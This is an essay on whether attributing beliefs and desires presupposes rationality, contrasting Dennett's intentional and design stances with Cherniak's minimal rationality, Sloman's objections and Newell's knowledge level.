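# Do Belief and Desire Presuppose Rationality? The Intentional Stance and the Design Stance

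## The three stances and what "presupposing rationality" can mean

People explain and predict what others do by saying what they believe, want and intend. For example, someone might say that a woman took the early train because she wanted a seat and thought the later one would be full. People also explain the behaviour of dogs, mice and machines this way. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) lists at least three uses of the term, including one for a theory of behaviour that people supposedly carry in their brains. On one influential view, the practice works only because the speaker treats the agent as rational. Critics reply that beliefs and desires are working parts of an agent, and that an agent can have them and use them badly. Much of the argument depends on what "presuppose" and "rational"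 mean, which a game of chess can help clarify.

### One chess move, predicted three ways

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its moves. Suppose your bishop has just attacked its queen, and you want to know how the computer will respond.

To take the physical stance is to predict a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature, ignoring what its parts are for. You could do this with Dennett's machine by tracing the electrical effects of your last keystroke through every circuit until it prints its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to do the calculation. People mostly save the physical stance for breakdowns, which no other stance can predict. For example, a player who notices floodwater in the cabinet can predict that the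 machine won't make another move.

Or you could get hold of the program and work through its instructions by hand. This is the design stance, which means predicting or explaining a system from how its design makes it work. You can describe the design coarsely, as parts that generate strategies and parts that test their consequences, or finely, down to transistors and switches. Either way, you ignore what the parts are made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if a part fails. To predict what the clock will do if you fill it with liquid helium, you have to go back to physics.

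The remaining method, the intentional stance, is to predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For the chess machine, you ask what a good player would do in its position: the most rational move, given its goals, the rules and whatever information or misinformation it has. It will probably move the queen to safety, unless it has a better move. You ignore the circuits and the program, but you need the extra assumption that the machine is well designed, not just that it works. Your prediction can fail if the program has a blind spot in the endgame, if several moves are equally good, or if you are weak at chess. Weakness at chess is now the usual problem, because an ordinary phone can run a program that outplays nearly everyone who might try to predict its moves, and they can safely predict little except that it will win.

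An intentional system, in Dennett's vocabulary, is anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well. "Intentional" here comes from Franz Brentano's term for the way mental states are about things, and in 1971 Dennett spelled it with a capital to distinguish it from the everyday sense of "on purpose". He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

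Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, found that Dennett uses "design stance" in two ways. Sometimes the predictor assumes only that the parts have functions. Sometimes the predictor also assumes a designer who had goals and beliefs and chose the parts for reasons, which means taking the intentional stance toward the designer. If the design stance always required a rational designer, it could not be an alternative to presupposing rationality. But a rival to Dennett needs only the first reading. A doctor, for example, can predict a good deal from the fact that a heart pumps blood without asking whether an engineer or natural selection is responsible.

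### What the predictor attributes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, and people have hardly any of them in mind at a given moment. A belief's content is what the belief is about, and English usually expresses it in a "that" clause. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, you may believe that it will rain while your neighbour hopes that it will.

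A desire differs from a belief in what counts as a failure. Wanting rain on a dry day is not a mistake, whereas believing that it is raining would be. On a common account, if you want something, believe that a certain action would bring it about and want nothing contrary more, you will typically form the intention to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives an example in which Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so you predict that Jay will stay away. The prediction takes so little effort that it is easy to overlook how much you are assuming about Jay.

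### The norms behind "rational"

It seems to assume that Jay will do the sensible thing. Philosophers and psychologists judge rationality by several standards. Consistency requires that your beliefs could all be true together. Logical closure requires much more, that you believe everything that follows logically from your beliefs. A third standard is that your beliefs fit the evidence, and a fourth is that your actions serve your ends.

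Expected utility theory turns the norm about ends into arithmetic. It says to choose the act with the highest average value, counting each possible outcome in proportion to its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, o ranges over its possible outcomes, P is probability and U is how much the agent values the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6 and you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Taking the umbrella gives you 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so you take it.

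An agent can satisfy one of these norms and violate another. A flat-earther with an ingenious answer to every photograph may be consistent but respond badly to evidence. Expected utility theory is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls a minimal account of rationality, because it sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate or the beliefs reasonable. A norm also doesn't have to describe how people behave. Expected utility theory mispredicts many real choices, but that alone does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

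Anyone who says that belief presupposes rationality therefore needs to say which norm of rationality they mean. When Dennett introduced the chess computer, he used "rationality" to mean only optimal design relative to a goal. A few pages later, when he discussed animals, he required something close to deductive closure, which means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

### Four claims in one phrase

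Even with the norm fixed, "presupposes" can mean several things, and writers switch between these meanings without saying so. Chater (2025), in *Foundations of Rationality*, reports that rationality is typically viewed as a prerequisite for interpreting a creature as having mental states at all. The passage continues with the claim that attributing a belief implies expecting the creature to act rationally on it. The first claim sounds like a condition on having a mind, while the second is about what the attributor expects.

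According to the *predictive claim*, we predict what an agent will do from its beliefs and desires by assuming that it is rational. Dennett argues for this with the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting on the left and cheese on the right. We expect the mouse to go right, but its beliefs and its wish to eat in safety support that expectation only if the mouse draws the obvious conclusion. If it might believe all this and go left anyway, attributing those beliefs and that wish to it rules out nothing it might do.

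The predictive claim would be in doubt if someone could predict just as well from beliefs and desires plus a record of how this kind of agent actually gets from them to action, mistakes included. Dennett himself sketched the beginnings of such a method. For a creature that infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" on some subjects but not on others, he suggested dropping the general rule and listing the subjects on which it holds. He thought that as the exceptions accumulated, the predictions would grow cumbersome and the predictor would end up in the design stance. That may be right, but the predictor could add many exceptions before then and would still be describing the creature in terms of beliefs.

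According to the *identification claim*, which concerns evidence, an observer cannot find out what an agent believes and wants without assuming some rationality. A man's standing under a tree is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is also evidence of that desire, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Dennett's answer to this circularity was that, in general, people must have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. In *Rationality in Linguistic Interpretation*, Labinaz finds that W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson make a similar link between interpreting people and crediting them with rationality. It would count against the claim if we could reliably identify beliefs and desires from an agent's program or brain without first asking whether they made sense together.

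The *constitutive claim*, that a state is a belief or desire only if it belongs to a largely rational pattern, is much stronger. It fits naturally with interpretationism, which Ball describes as the view that a correct interpretation determines what a subject's mental states are. One clear case of an agent whose beliefs and desires formed no rational pattern would refute the constitutive claim.

Some philosophers hold a milder view that is easy to confuse with the constitutive claim. They think it is part of the essence of belief that if you believe P, and believe that P implies Q, then you *should* believe Q. This view does not by itself require that believers be largely rational, because a rule can apply to people who keep breaking it.

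The last claim, the *psychological claim*, is that people do in fact assume rationality when they attribute beliefs and desires. Dennett said in *True Believers* that people use the intentional strategy "all the time". Alvin Goldman, in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), complained that philosophers had not been psychological enough about this and asked how ordinary interpreters actually reach their judgements. Experiments could count against the claim if they showed people freely attributing beliefs and desires to someone while expecting that person to reason badly from them.

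These claims can be true or false separately. The predictive claim could be true and the constitutive claim false, just as you predict when an alarm clock will ring by assuming that it works, although a broken alarm clock is still an alarm clock. The identification claim could also be true without the constitutive one, because a fact can exist even when nobody has the means to discover it. Conversely, the constitutive claim could be true without the identification claim. People recognised water for thousands of years without knowing about hydrogen, and they might likewise attribute beliefs by habit, or by imagining themselves in the other person's place, even if only a largely rational creature could have any. The constitutive claim could also be true without the predictive one, if the rationality it required were so minimal that assuming it predicted almost nothing.

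### Perfect and partial rationality

Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) distinguishes three answers to how much rationality an agent must have. An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. An ideally rational agent takes all such actions, while a minimally rational agent attempts some but not necessarily all of them. A "null" requirement sets no constraint. One example is the theory that people believe exactly what they would say yes to, however incoherent those beliefs are and whatever they then do.

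Nobody could meet the ideal. Any belief has infinitely many logical consequences, most of them too long to state in a lifetime. Requiring people to infer only the useful ones doesn't help much. Cherniak's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Many people had wanted all their lives to know whether it followed from the axioms of number theory and could not work it out, but nobody concluded that they did not accept the axioms. Trying to live up to the ideal would even be irrational, since a creature with limited time has more important things to do than find every inconsistency in its beliefs.

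Cherniak argued that requiring no rationality fails for the opposite reason, because every action would then be equally probable and we could predict nothing by attributing beliefs. That leaves a requirement of minimal rationality. He added that the agent must also avoid *enough* inappropriate actions, since otherwise a creature behaving at random would eventually qualify as having any belief we chose to attribute to it.

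Two steps in this argument are questionable. The first is the claim that without rationality every action is equally probable, which follows only if the predictor knows nothing else about the agent. Someone who regularly infers "A" from "B" and "if A then B" reasons badly but is quite easy to predict. The second is the inference from what predictors need to what believers must be like. Cherniak claims that minimal rationality is a necessary condition for having beliefs, but he supports this constitutive claim largely with premises about prediction.

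Dennett started by assuming perfect rationality and revised downward as circumstances required. In 1971 he doubted that anyone could justify a stopping point short of perfection. Cherniak replied that psychological theories could justify one, by describing which inferences people find easy and how memory brings some beliefs to mind together. Thagard and Nisbett, in *Rationality and Charity*, also favoured a moderate standard, one that allows us to judge people irrational when the evidence supports it. Cherniak's reply makes it harder to keep the intentional and design stances separate, because facts about memory and ease of inference are facts about human design.

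The AI researcher Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, proposed describing an agent only by its knowledge, goals and possible actions, and found it unclear in what sense a system without rationality could have knowledge. Aaron Sloman (1994), in *Semantics in an intelligent control system*, objected that Dennett and Newell both assume rationality. Dennett understood belief and desire as what a rational agent would have, whereas Sloman understood them as parts of an information-processing design, which can be a bad one. If Sloman is right, an agent could have real beliefs and desires and use them badly, so the constitutive claim would be false and assuming rationality would be at most a useful shortcut for prediction. The psychological claim could still be true, since people may rely on the shortcut whether or not belief requires rationality.

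## Dennett: belief and desire as what a rational agent would have

Sloman wrote that Dennett understood belief and desire as what a rational agent would have, which describes a procedure as much as a theory. Dennett set out the procedure in *True Believers*, and it doesn't require looking inside anybody's head. You decide to treat something as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. "Ought" here means something like "would, if it were sensible", rather than a moral obligation.

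### From a situation to a set of beliefs

To work out what an agent believes, Dennett proposed crediting it with every truth that its experience has made available and that matters to its interests. If you sat in a crowded room, you could have worked out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but you almost certainly didn't, because you didn't care. But a man who watched someone load a gun will struggle to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded.

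The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs. Dennett thought that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett doubted that anyone could count beliefs, but if they could, he expected the rule to cover more than nine in ten. Even a philosopher whose physics was entirely wrong would be right about which house he lived in. Dennett's estimate is probably correct, but arguments about whether someone is rational are usually about the beliefs the rule leaves out.

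Dennett began the list of desires with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, which nobody needs a further reason to want. The agent will also want whatever it believes to be the best means to its ends. A bizarre or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does. Speech complicates this because people can order a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, and an observer couldn't attribute such a specific desire to a creature that couldn't ask for it. Dennett suspected that speech also makes desires look more exact than they are, and compared this to a waiter responding to an order of baked beans by asking how many. That people express their beliefs and desires in sentences is therefore a poor reason to think that their heads contain sentences.

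He condensed the procedure into three rules in another essay, *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981), which the philosopher Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes. In paraphrase:

1. A system has the beliefs it ought to have, given what it can perceive, what it needs to know and what has happened to it.
2. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them.
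3. It does what it would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and desires to do.

*True Believers* uses a telephone call to show how much you can predict with the rules. You are in Mrs Gardner's kitchen when the phone rings, and you hear only her side. She calls the caller "dear", repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to buy a bottle of wine and drive carefully. By the first rule, the caller believes that she wants wine, because she has just said so, and knows the way home and where to buy a bottle. By the second, the caller wants to arrive alive and presumably wants the dinner to go well. By the third, the caller will stop at a shop, get back into the car and drive home. So you predict that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle.

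You still don't know which shop or which wine. Dennett accepted that limit. In chess, too, the strategy often leaves perhaps half a dozen sensible moves instead of one. But a chess position usually allows many legal moves, so narrowing them to six is very useful.

### Why the predictor has to assume rationality

Dennett needed the assumption of rationality partly because an observer needs some basis for attributing beliefs. In *Intentional Systems*, he imagined landing on a planet whose inhabitants could be as different from human beings as you like. You can't ask them what they think, but if you can find out what endangers and sustains them, you can estimate which goals would suit them and what information would help them, and attribute beliefs and desires accordingly. This requires only the concepts of rationality, perception and action, so you needn't suppose that they sleep, listen or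 hope.

Dennett's other reason, which he illustrated with the mouse, is that we can't predict what a creature will do from its beliefs unless it draws the right conclusions from them. He argued that the mouse doesn't need to believe any truths of logic to do this, because the predictor can attribute rules to it in place of some beliefs. Suppose the mouse believes that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. It only has to follow the rule that leads from those two beliefs to the conclusion. The predictor could even drop the "if" belief and give the mouse a rule that takes it straight from "cat on the left" to "don't go left", and the prediction would be the same.

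With that last step, Dennett concedes more than he seems to have noticed. A rule leading straight from cats to avoidance is a fact about how mice work rather than a rule of logic, and someone could learn it by watching mice. The rule that agents come to know about what they are exposed to is likewise at least partly a generalisation about eyes, ears and memory. The assumption of rationality is most useful on the distant planet, where you know nothing else about the inhabitants. For creatures we have studied, we can instead make predictions from what we have learned about how they work.

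Dennett expected the assumption of rationality to hold up because of natural selection. Populations survive by responding to common events in ways that generally help them propagate, so their beliefs and goals will mostly suit their surroundings. He was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He thought the prediction would work just as well for any Martians we could talk to, because it doesn't rely on any particular facts about human psychology.

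Stich disputes the step from natural selection to rationality. Even if evolution makes creatures largely rational, that would be a discovery about evolved creatures and wouldn't show that an irrational believer is impossible. Dennett also made the stronger claim. If a mutation produced states that were mostly false, he wrote, they would not deserve the name of beliefs, and "a false belief system is a conceptual impossibility". This is a claim about what the word "belief" covers, so natural selection can't support it.

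Dennett also didn't think that assuming rationality explained intelligence. A theorist who calls something in the brain a "message" takes for granted that another part of the brain can understand it. Dennett called this taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by showing how a mechanism could do the understanding. He praised AI researchers for starting with a problem stated in terms of information and decisions and working towards a design that solves it. So he agreed with Sloman that a full explanation of intelligent behaviour has to describe the design, but they disagreed about whether beliefs are part of that design.

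### Beliefs without inner parts

Stich recounts Dennett's clearest example of why you might not find internal states that correspond to beliefs and desires. Engineers build two robots, Ruth and Sally, to match a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as you like. Sally produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs but computes them differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict Sally's behavior as well as they predict Ruth's, so the three are indistinguishable from the intentional stance, even though nothing in Sally works the way Mary's mind does.

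Dennett therefore called beliefs and desires "calculation-bound entities". They belong to the method of prediction, and a system can have them without a separate inner state for each one. He didn't rule out such states. In *True Believers* he expected some weakened version of the idea that brains store sentences to prove correct, because it was hard to see how else a finite brain could hold so much. But he treated that as a question for brain research, and people would be believers whatever the answer.

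Dennett's concession that Sally's delays and errors might not match Mary's weakens the example. The two are equivalent only if you describe what they do in everyday terms and ignore how they go wrong. Anyone who wanted to predict Mary's mistakes would have a design-related reason to care which robot was the better model of her.

Dennett did not count a lectern as having beliefs, even though attributing them to it yields successful predictions. We could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, and so predict that it won't move. But we knew that beforehand, so the beliefs add nothing. He did allow the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. These have very little content, since the same device could control the water in a tank if it were connected differently. As it gains eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel,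 it becomes harder to use for anything except heating a room. Dennett saw no point in this progression at which real belief begins.

Dennett also had to answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who were good enough physicists could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. If belief depends on the usefulness of a strategy, then we would seem not to be believers from their point of view, because they wouldn't need the strategy. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers, but they don't understand what happened unless they also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. A Martian could also predict the car's arrival in Mrs Gardner's drive, but only by calculating every turn and every braking on the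 way, and your success after hearing half a phone call would look like magic to the Martian.

### When a pattern is real

Critics still wanted to know whether Dennett thought beliefs existed. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point that nobody will find by taking an object apart, but physicists have good reason to take it seriously. He then proposed a test for when a pattern is real.

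Picture a grid of 900 dots that form five black bars on a white background. You could send it to someone dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or you could describe the bars in a sentence. Now flip some of the dots at random. You can still describe the bars and add a list of exceptions, and if each dot has a chance *p* of being flipped, the shortest list will average about

900 × [p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))] bits.

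If one dot in a hundred is flipped, specifying which ones takes about 73 bits. If a quarter are flipped, it takes about 730, still fewer than the 900 needed to list every dot. If half are flipped, it takes 900, and the bars are gone. By Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

Dennett applied the idea to belief using John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next tick, and all other cells go off. You can predict the grid perfectly from that rule. Mathematicians have proved that a suitable arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so such an arrangement could play chess. To predict its next move from the rule, you would have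 to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. From the intentional stance, you find the best move on the board and predict that the computer will make it. You will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but this takes far less work.

Dennett called his position mild realism. He held that the pattern of belief and desire is objectively there, though only someone who takes the intentional stance will see it. The pattern also affects what happens. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what people take the sign to mean than from the colour of its lettering.

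Philosophers still dispute how real this makes beliefs. Millhouse (2021) finds the extent of Dennett's realism unclear and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern.

Rationality is not part of Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real, so a creature that made the same mistake every Tuesday would also have a real pattern. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in some data. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many wrong predictions, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise. Dennett judged both patterns real and the choice between them practical. Someone who predicts people from their beliefs and desires plus their usual errors is in Brown's position. By Dennett's reasoning, that person's pattern is as real as the purely rational one.

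Dennett gave a reason to expect the rational pattern in living things: natural selection favours rules a good designer would choose. That makes it likely that creatures will be roughly rational, but the more detailed pattern is still just as much a pattern of belief.

### How much irrationality a believer can have

In Dennett's account, someone predicting an agent's behavior starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward. He argued in *True Believers* that the infinitely many implications of the agent's beliefs cause no practical trouble, because the predictor cares only about the few that bear on what the agent is about to do. In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, his reply to Stich, he denied that rationality was either logical closure or perfect consistency, and he declined to define it. As Stich describes the position, a full account must await a future theory related to logic,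 decision theory and game theory, and until then we rely on our intuitions about what makes sense.

Dennett used a chess comparison to defend his 1971 doubt that there is any stopping point short of perfect rationality. If poor chess players unknowingly made an average of three illegal moves per game, we would say they were breaking the rules of ordinary chess, not playing a variant that permits three illegal moves. Dennett thought that a theory of belief with a built-in allowance for error would similarly confuse breaking the rules with following different ones. This is a good argument against writing mistakes into the rules. But the poor players are still playing chess, and by the same reasoning, people who break the rules of good thinking still have beliefs.

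Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent wanted something else or hadn't heard some relevant fact, and only later question whether the agent is rational. Such explanations could protect the assumption of rationality from any evidence. Dennett thought absurdity set a limit on them, so an interpretation is suspect if it requires saying, for example, that a woman didn't believe a gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates.

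Past that point the predictor falls back on the design stance. Dennett's example was an asylum attendant managing a patient who compulsively does the opposite of what anyone suggests. The attendant has learned how this patient responds and uses that knowledge instead of reasoning about what would be sensible for the patient to do.

In milder cases, such as self-deception, Dennett held that there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. He compared specifying the person's beliefs to drawing the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer who knows the design can often say which parts still work. Healthy people's beliefs can be indeterminate too. In an example from *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones interpret a woman called Ella in ways that are equally reliable over the years but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett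 held that even the outcome need not show which of them had described her real beliefs.

### Dennett on the four claims

Dennett fully accepted the predictive claim. He also accepted the identification claim and extended it to evidence from the brain. He argued that if a neurologist could read off your brain every sentence you would agree to, those sentences might be your beliefs, or they might merely be sentences that something in your brain makes you agree to. In his view, we could decide which only by asking how consistent, reasonable and true they were as a set.

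Dennett's version of the constitutive claim is less direct. On his view, to be a believer is to be predictable from the intentional stance, and the stance assumes rationality. So a lot depends on where the intentional stance ends. In 1971 Dennett said that anyone who wants to predict the actual behaviour of bad chess players should stop talking about chess moves and talk about their tendencies to push bits of wood around. But chess teachers predict that beginners will try to castle out of check, which is an illegal move described in the language of chess. Twenty years later Dennett gave "She thinks she should get her queen out early" as an example of a personal quirk visible from the intentional stance. If the pattern seen from that stance can include such quirks, belief may require only a little rationality.

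Dennett also asserted the psychological claim, mostly because such predictions come easily to us and we are slow to call each other irrational. But this claim mattered less to his project. Stich points out that Dennett wanted to improve the everyday concepts so that science could use them, rather than describe them with all their faults. So if experiments showed that ordinary people expect one another to be irrational, he could give up the psychological claim and keep the other three.

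## Newell: the knowledge level and the principle of rationality

Newell arrived at a view much like Dennett's by thinking about how AI researchers talked about their programs. They often explained what a program did by what it knew, saying for example that a theorem prover had taken some step because it "knows the distributive law". They could describe the program's data structures exactly, but nobody had an exact account of the knowledge. Two researchers sent the field a long questionnaire about it, and the eighty or so people who replied agreed on nothing of substance. In August 1980, in the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell asked what a system has when it has knowledge.

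### One more level in the computer

Engineers describe the same computer at several levels. At one level, currents flow through circuits. At a higher level, strings of bits move between registers, and higher still, a program manipulates symbols. Newell defined a level by its medium (what the system processes), its components (which do the processing), the rules for putting components together, and the laws of behaviour used to predict what the assembled system will do. He proposed one more level, directly above the symbol level.

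| Level | Medium | Components | Law of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register-transfer level | Strings of bits | Registers and functional units | Logical operations |
| Symbol level | Symbols and expressions | Memories and operations | Step-by-step interpretation of a program |
| Knowledge level | Knowledge | Goals, actions and a body | The principle of rationality |

You can use each level of a computer system without knowing about the others, which is why programmers can work without understanding electronics. But engineers can also build each level out of the one below, and a fault at a lower level sometimes causes behaviour that can't be explained at the higher one, as when a correct program prints rubbish because the chip is overheating.

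An agent at the knowledge level has almost no internal structure. Its knowledge has no maximum size and no format, and it never forgets what it learns. Newell defined the agent this way so that you could predict its behaviour from what it knows, what it wants and what it can physically do, without knowing anything about its insides.

### The principle and its auxiliaries

According to Newell's principle of rationality, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell used "select" in a slightly unusual sense, to mean that the action joins a list of candidates, from which the agent then performs one.

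Often several actions would achieve the same goal. Newell's first auxiliary principle, the *equipotence of acceptable actions*, keeps all of them on the list, because as far as that goal is concerned one is as good as another. His second, the *preference for joint goal satisfaction*, applies when the agent has two goals. If S(g) is the set of actions that the agent knows will lead to goal g, the candidates are now the actions in both sets:

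S(g₁ and g₂) = S(g₁) ∩ S(g₂)

Suppose the woman who caught the early train because she wanted a seat also wanted to reach work by nine, and could instead have taken the later train, driven, or waited for the mid-morning train.

- Actions she knows will get her there by nine: early train, later train, car.
- Actions she knows will get her a seat: early train, car, mid-morning train.
- Actions that do both: early train, car.

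The principle can't narrow her options further, because the early train and the car are equally acceptable. If she also wants to avoid paying for parking, we can rule out the car and predict that she will take the early train. Newell pointed out that general goals like saving money or effort often settle a choice this way.

The sets depend on what she knows, so a fact she hasn't learned doesn't change them. If the railway has cancelled the early train and she hasn't heard, she will still select it, and we should expect her to be on the platform.

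The principle doesn't require her to find the *best* action, so it is weaker than expected utility theory and weaker than Dennett's assumption that the chess computer will find the best move. It can also be true of her without any part of her applying it. Newell compared it to the principle in optics that light takes the quickest path, which is true even though light doesn't compare routes.

### Where the principle gives out

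The second auxiliary principle fails if no action is in both sets. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out what is behind each door and that the woman is her chief rival. She nods towards a door, her lover goes straight to it, and the story ends without revealing what was behind it.

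The princess wants her lover alive and she wants him not to marry her rival. Each door achieves only one of these goals, so no choice satisfies both. You could know everything she knows and still not know which door she sent him to. Newell didn't think this was a fault in his theory. "The dilemma belongs to the princess", he wrote, and nothing guarantees that a person's goals are compatible or that some higher principle will reconcile them.

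A decision theorist would object that the princess must have preferred one outcome, and that we could predict her choice if we gave each outcome a utility. Newell allowed that we can add preferences between goals. But he thought that a complete set of preferences, covering every choice in every situation, would abandon the project of deriving what an agent does from what it knows, because it would just list what the agent does. I think he is right about the princess if the only evidence for her preference is the door she chose. If we could estimate her preference from how she had behaved in earlier fits of jealousy, we could really predict her choice, but the prediction would come from facts about her character rather than from her being rational.

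Uncertainty causes a different problem. If the early train runs on time only nine days in ten, the woman doesn't know that it will get her to work by nine, and strictly speaking the principle doesn't apply. Newell mentioned two standard repairs, choosing the action with the highest expected value or choosing the one with the smallest possible loss. These can lead to different actions, and he denied that any extension of the principle would always settle what an agent will do. Perhaps no state of knowledge would settle it.

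Newell called the knowledge level *radically incomplete* because a full description of an agent's knowledge and goals often doesn't determine what the agent will do next, whereas a full description of a program and its inputs does determine what the program will do. He expected whole ranges of behaviour to be describable only at the symbol level.

### Knowledge as whatever makes the principle work

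Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. The definition doesn't mention sentences in the head or any other structure. It also explains why we are puzzled when someone who knows that two and two make four writes down five.

This looks circular, because if knowledge is whatever makes the principle true, no behaviour could show the principle to be false. Newell nevertheless presented the existence of the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis that might be "dead wrong". I think we can reconcile these by holding the knowledge we attribute fixed while the situation changes. If you say a man knows about cars, you should be able to predict what he will do with a flat battery as well as with a slipping fan belt. If you had to credit him with different knowledge for every repair, the hypothesis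 would have failed for him.

The definition also commits Newell to logical closure, which means that if we credit someone with a set of statements, we credit them with everything that follows from those statements. Anyone who accepts the axioms of number theory would therefore know every theorem. He illustrated the reason with chess, asking how many facts about a position could matter to a player who wants to win, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, or could if the bishop moved. The list has no obvious end, so nobody could write it down in advance. A player's brain holds something finite and works out the answers as they come up. An observer who doesn't know how it does this has no basis for saying where the player will stop, and has to assume that the player will work out whatever the right move requires.

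Newell knew that philosophers had long ago rejected this idea, because it is easy to think of people who don't know what follows from what they know. He accepted "whole meadows of counterexamples" and replied that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is a good way to predict that you can find your own bedroom and add up a column of figures, but a bad way to predict whether you will remember a telephone number you have just looked up, or what you can prove from axioms you first saw ten minutes ago.

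He also saw that calling a theory an approximation can be a way to dodge any objection. His answer was that AI had a second theory, at the symbol level, to go with the first. Symbol-level models describe how a system gets from what it has stored to an action, usually by searching through possibilities, so they can explain when it will fall short. I think this is a good defence of closure as a tool for prediction. It is less help to anyone who wants closure to be part of what knowledge *is*, because real agents always have stored structures and imperfect search, but never the closed set of consequences.

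### Access, and mixed models

Newell summed up the relation between the knowledge level and the symbol level as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation holds knowledge in a form that makes some of it easy to access and some of it hard.

A puzzle he mentions elsewhere in the address shows how much access matters. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with dominoes that each cover two squares. Trying out arrangements could take years. But the task is impossible, because opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. Someone who is still laying out dominoes knows the rules and the layout of the board as well as someone who has counted the colours. At the knowledge level, both already know that the task is impossible, but they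 differ in their access to that knowledge.

The same division affects what psychologists can measure. Young and West (2018) write in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level* that if people know the answer to a question, you can predict that they will be able to give it, but how long they take depends on how they store and retrieve the answer.

Newell thought that people often combine the knowledge level with a few rough ideas about processing because the knowledge level leaves out so much. He called these mixed models and said that they were what people meant by "man-in-the-street psychology". For example, we assume that people forget some of what they once knew, that they see what follows from a fact only if they think it through, and that they think less when rushed or under stress. A teacher who gives the class longer for a hard question is using a mixed model. Newell admitted that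 these models are untidy, but he thought they were often better than pure knowledge-level models.

This matters for the predictive claim because, if ordinary people predict better by allowing for forgetting and haste, they don't predict by assuming rationality alone. They would still be describing the people concerned as knowing and wanting things. Dennett thought that a predictor who added enough exceptions would end up in the design stance, whereas Newell considered it normal to mix the intentional and design stances.

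Newell also thought that an observer uses the knowledge level through what he called simulation. You pretend to have the other person's goals, look at the surroundings you both share, and see what you would do. This requires you to *be* roughly rational, but you don't need a theory of rationality, or even the concept.

### Real levels and useful stances

Newell thought that he and Dennett were concerned with "exactly the same class of systems", and that rationality played the same role in both theories. He matched the knowledge level to Dennett's intentional stance, and the symbol level to Dennett's flow diagrams of how a program works. The main difference, as he saw it, was that Dennett's stances belonged to the observer, while his own levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". Dennett discussed the knowledge level in *Is there an Autonomous 'Knowledge Level'?* (1986), and Newell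 returned to the comparison in a comment on Dennett, *The intentional stance and the knowledge level* (1988).

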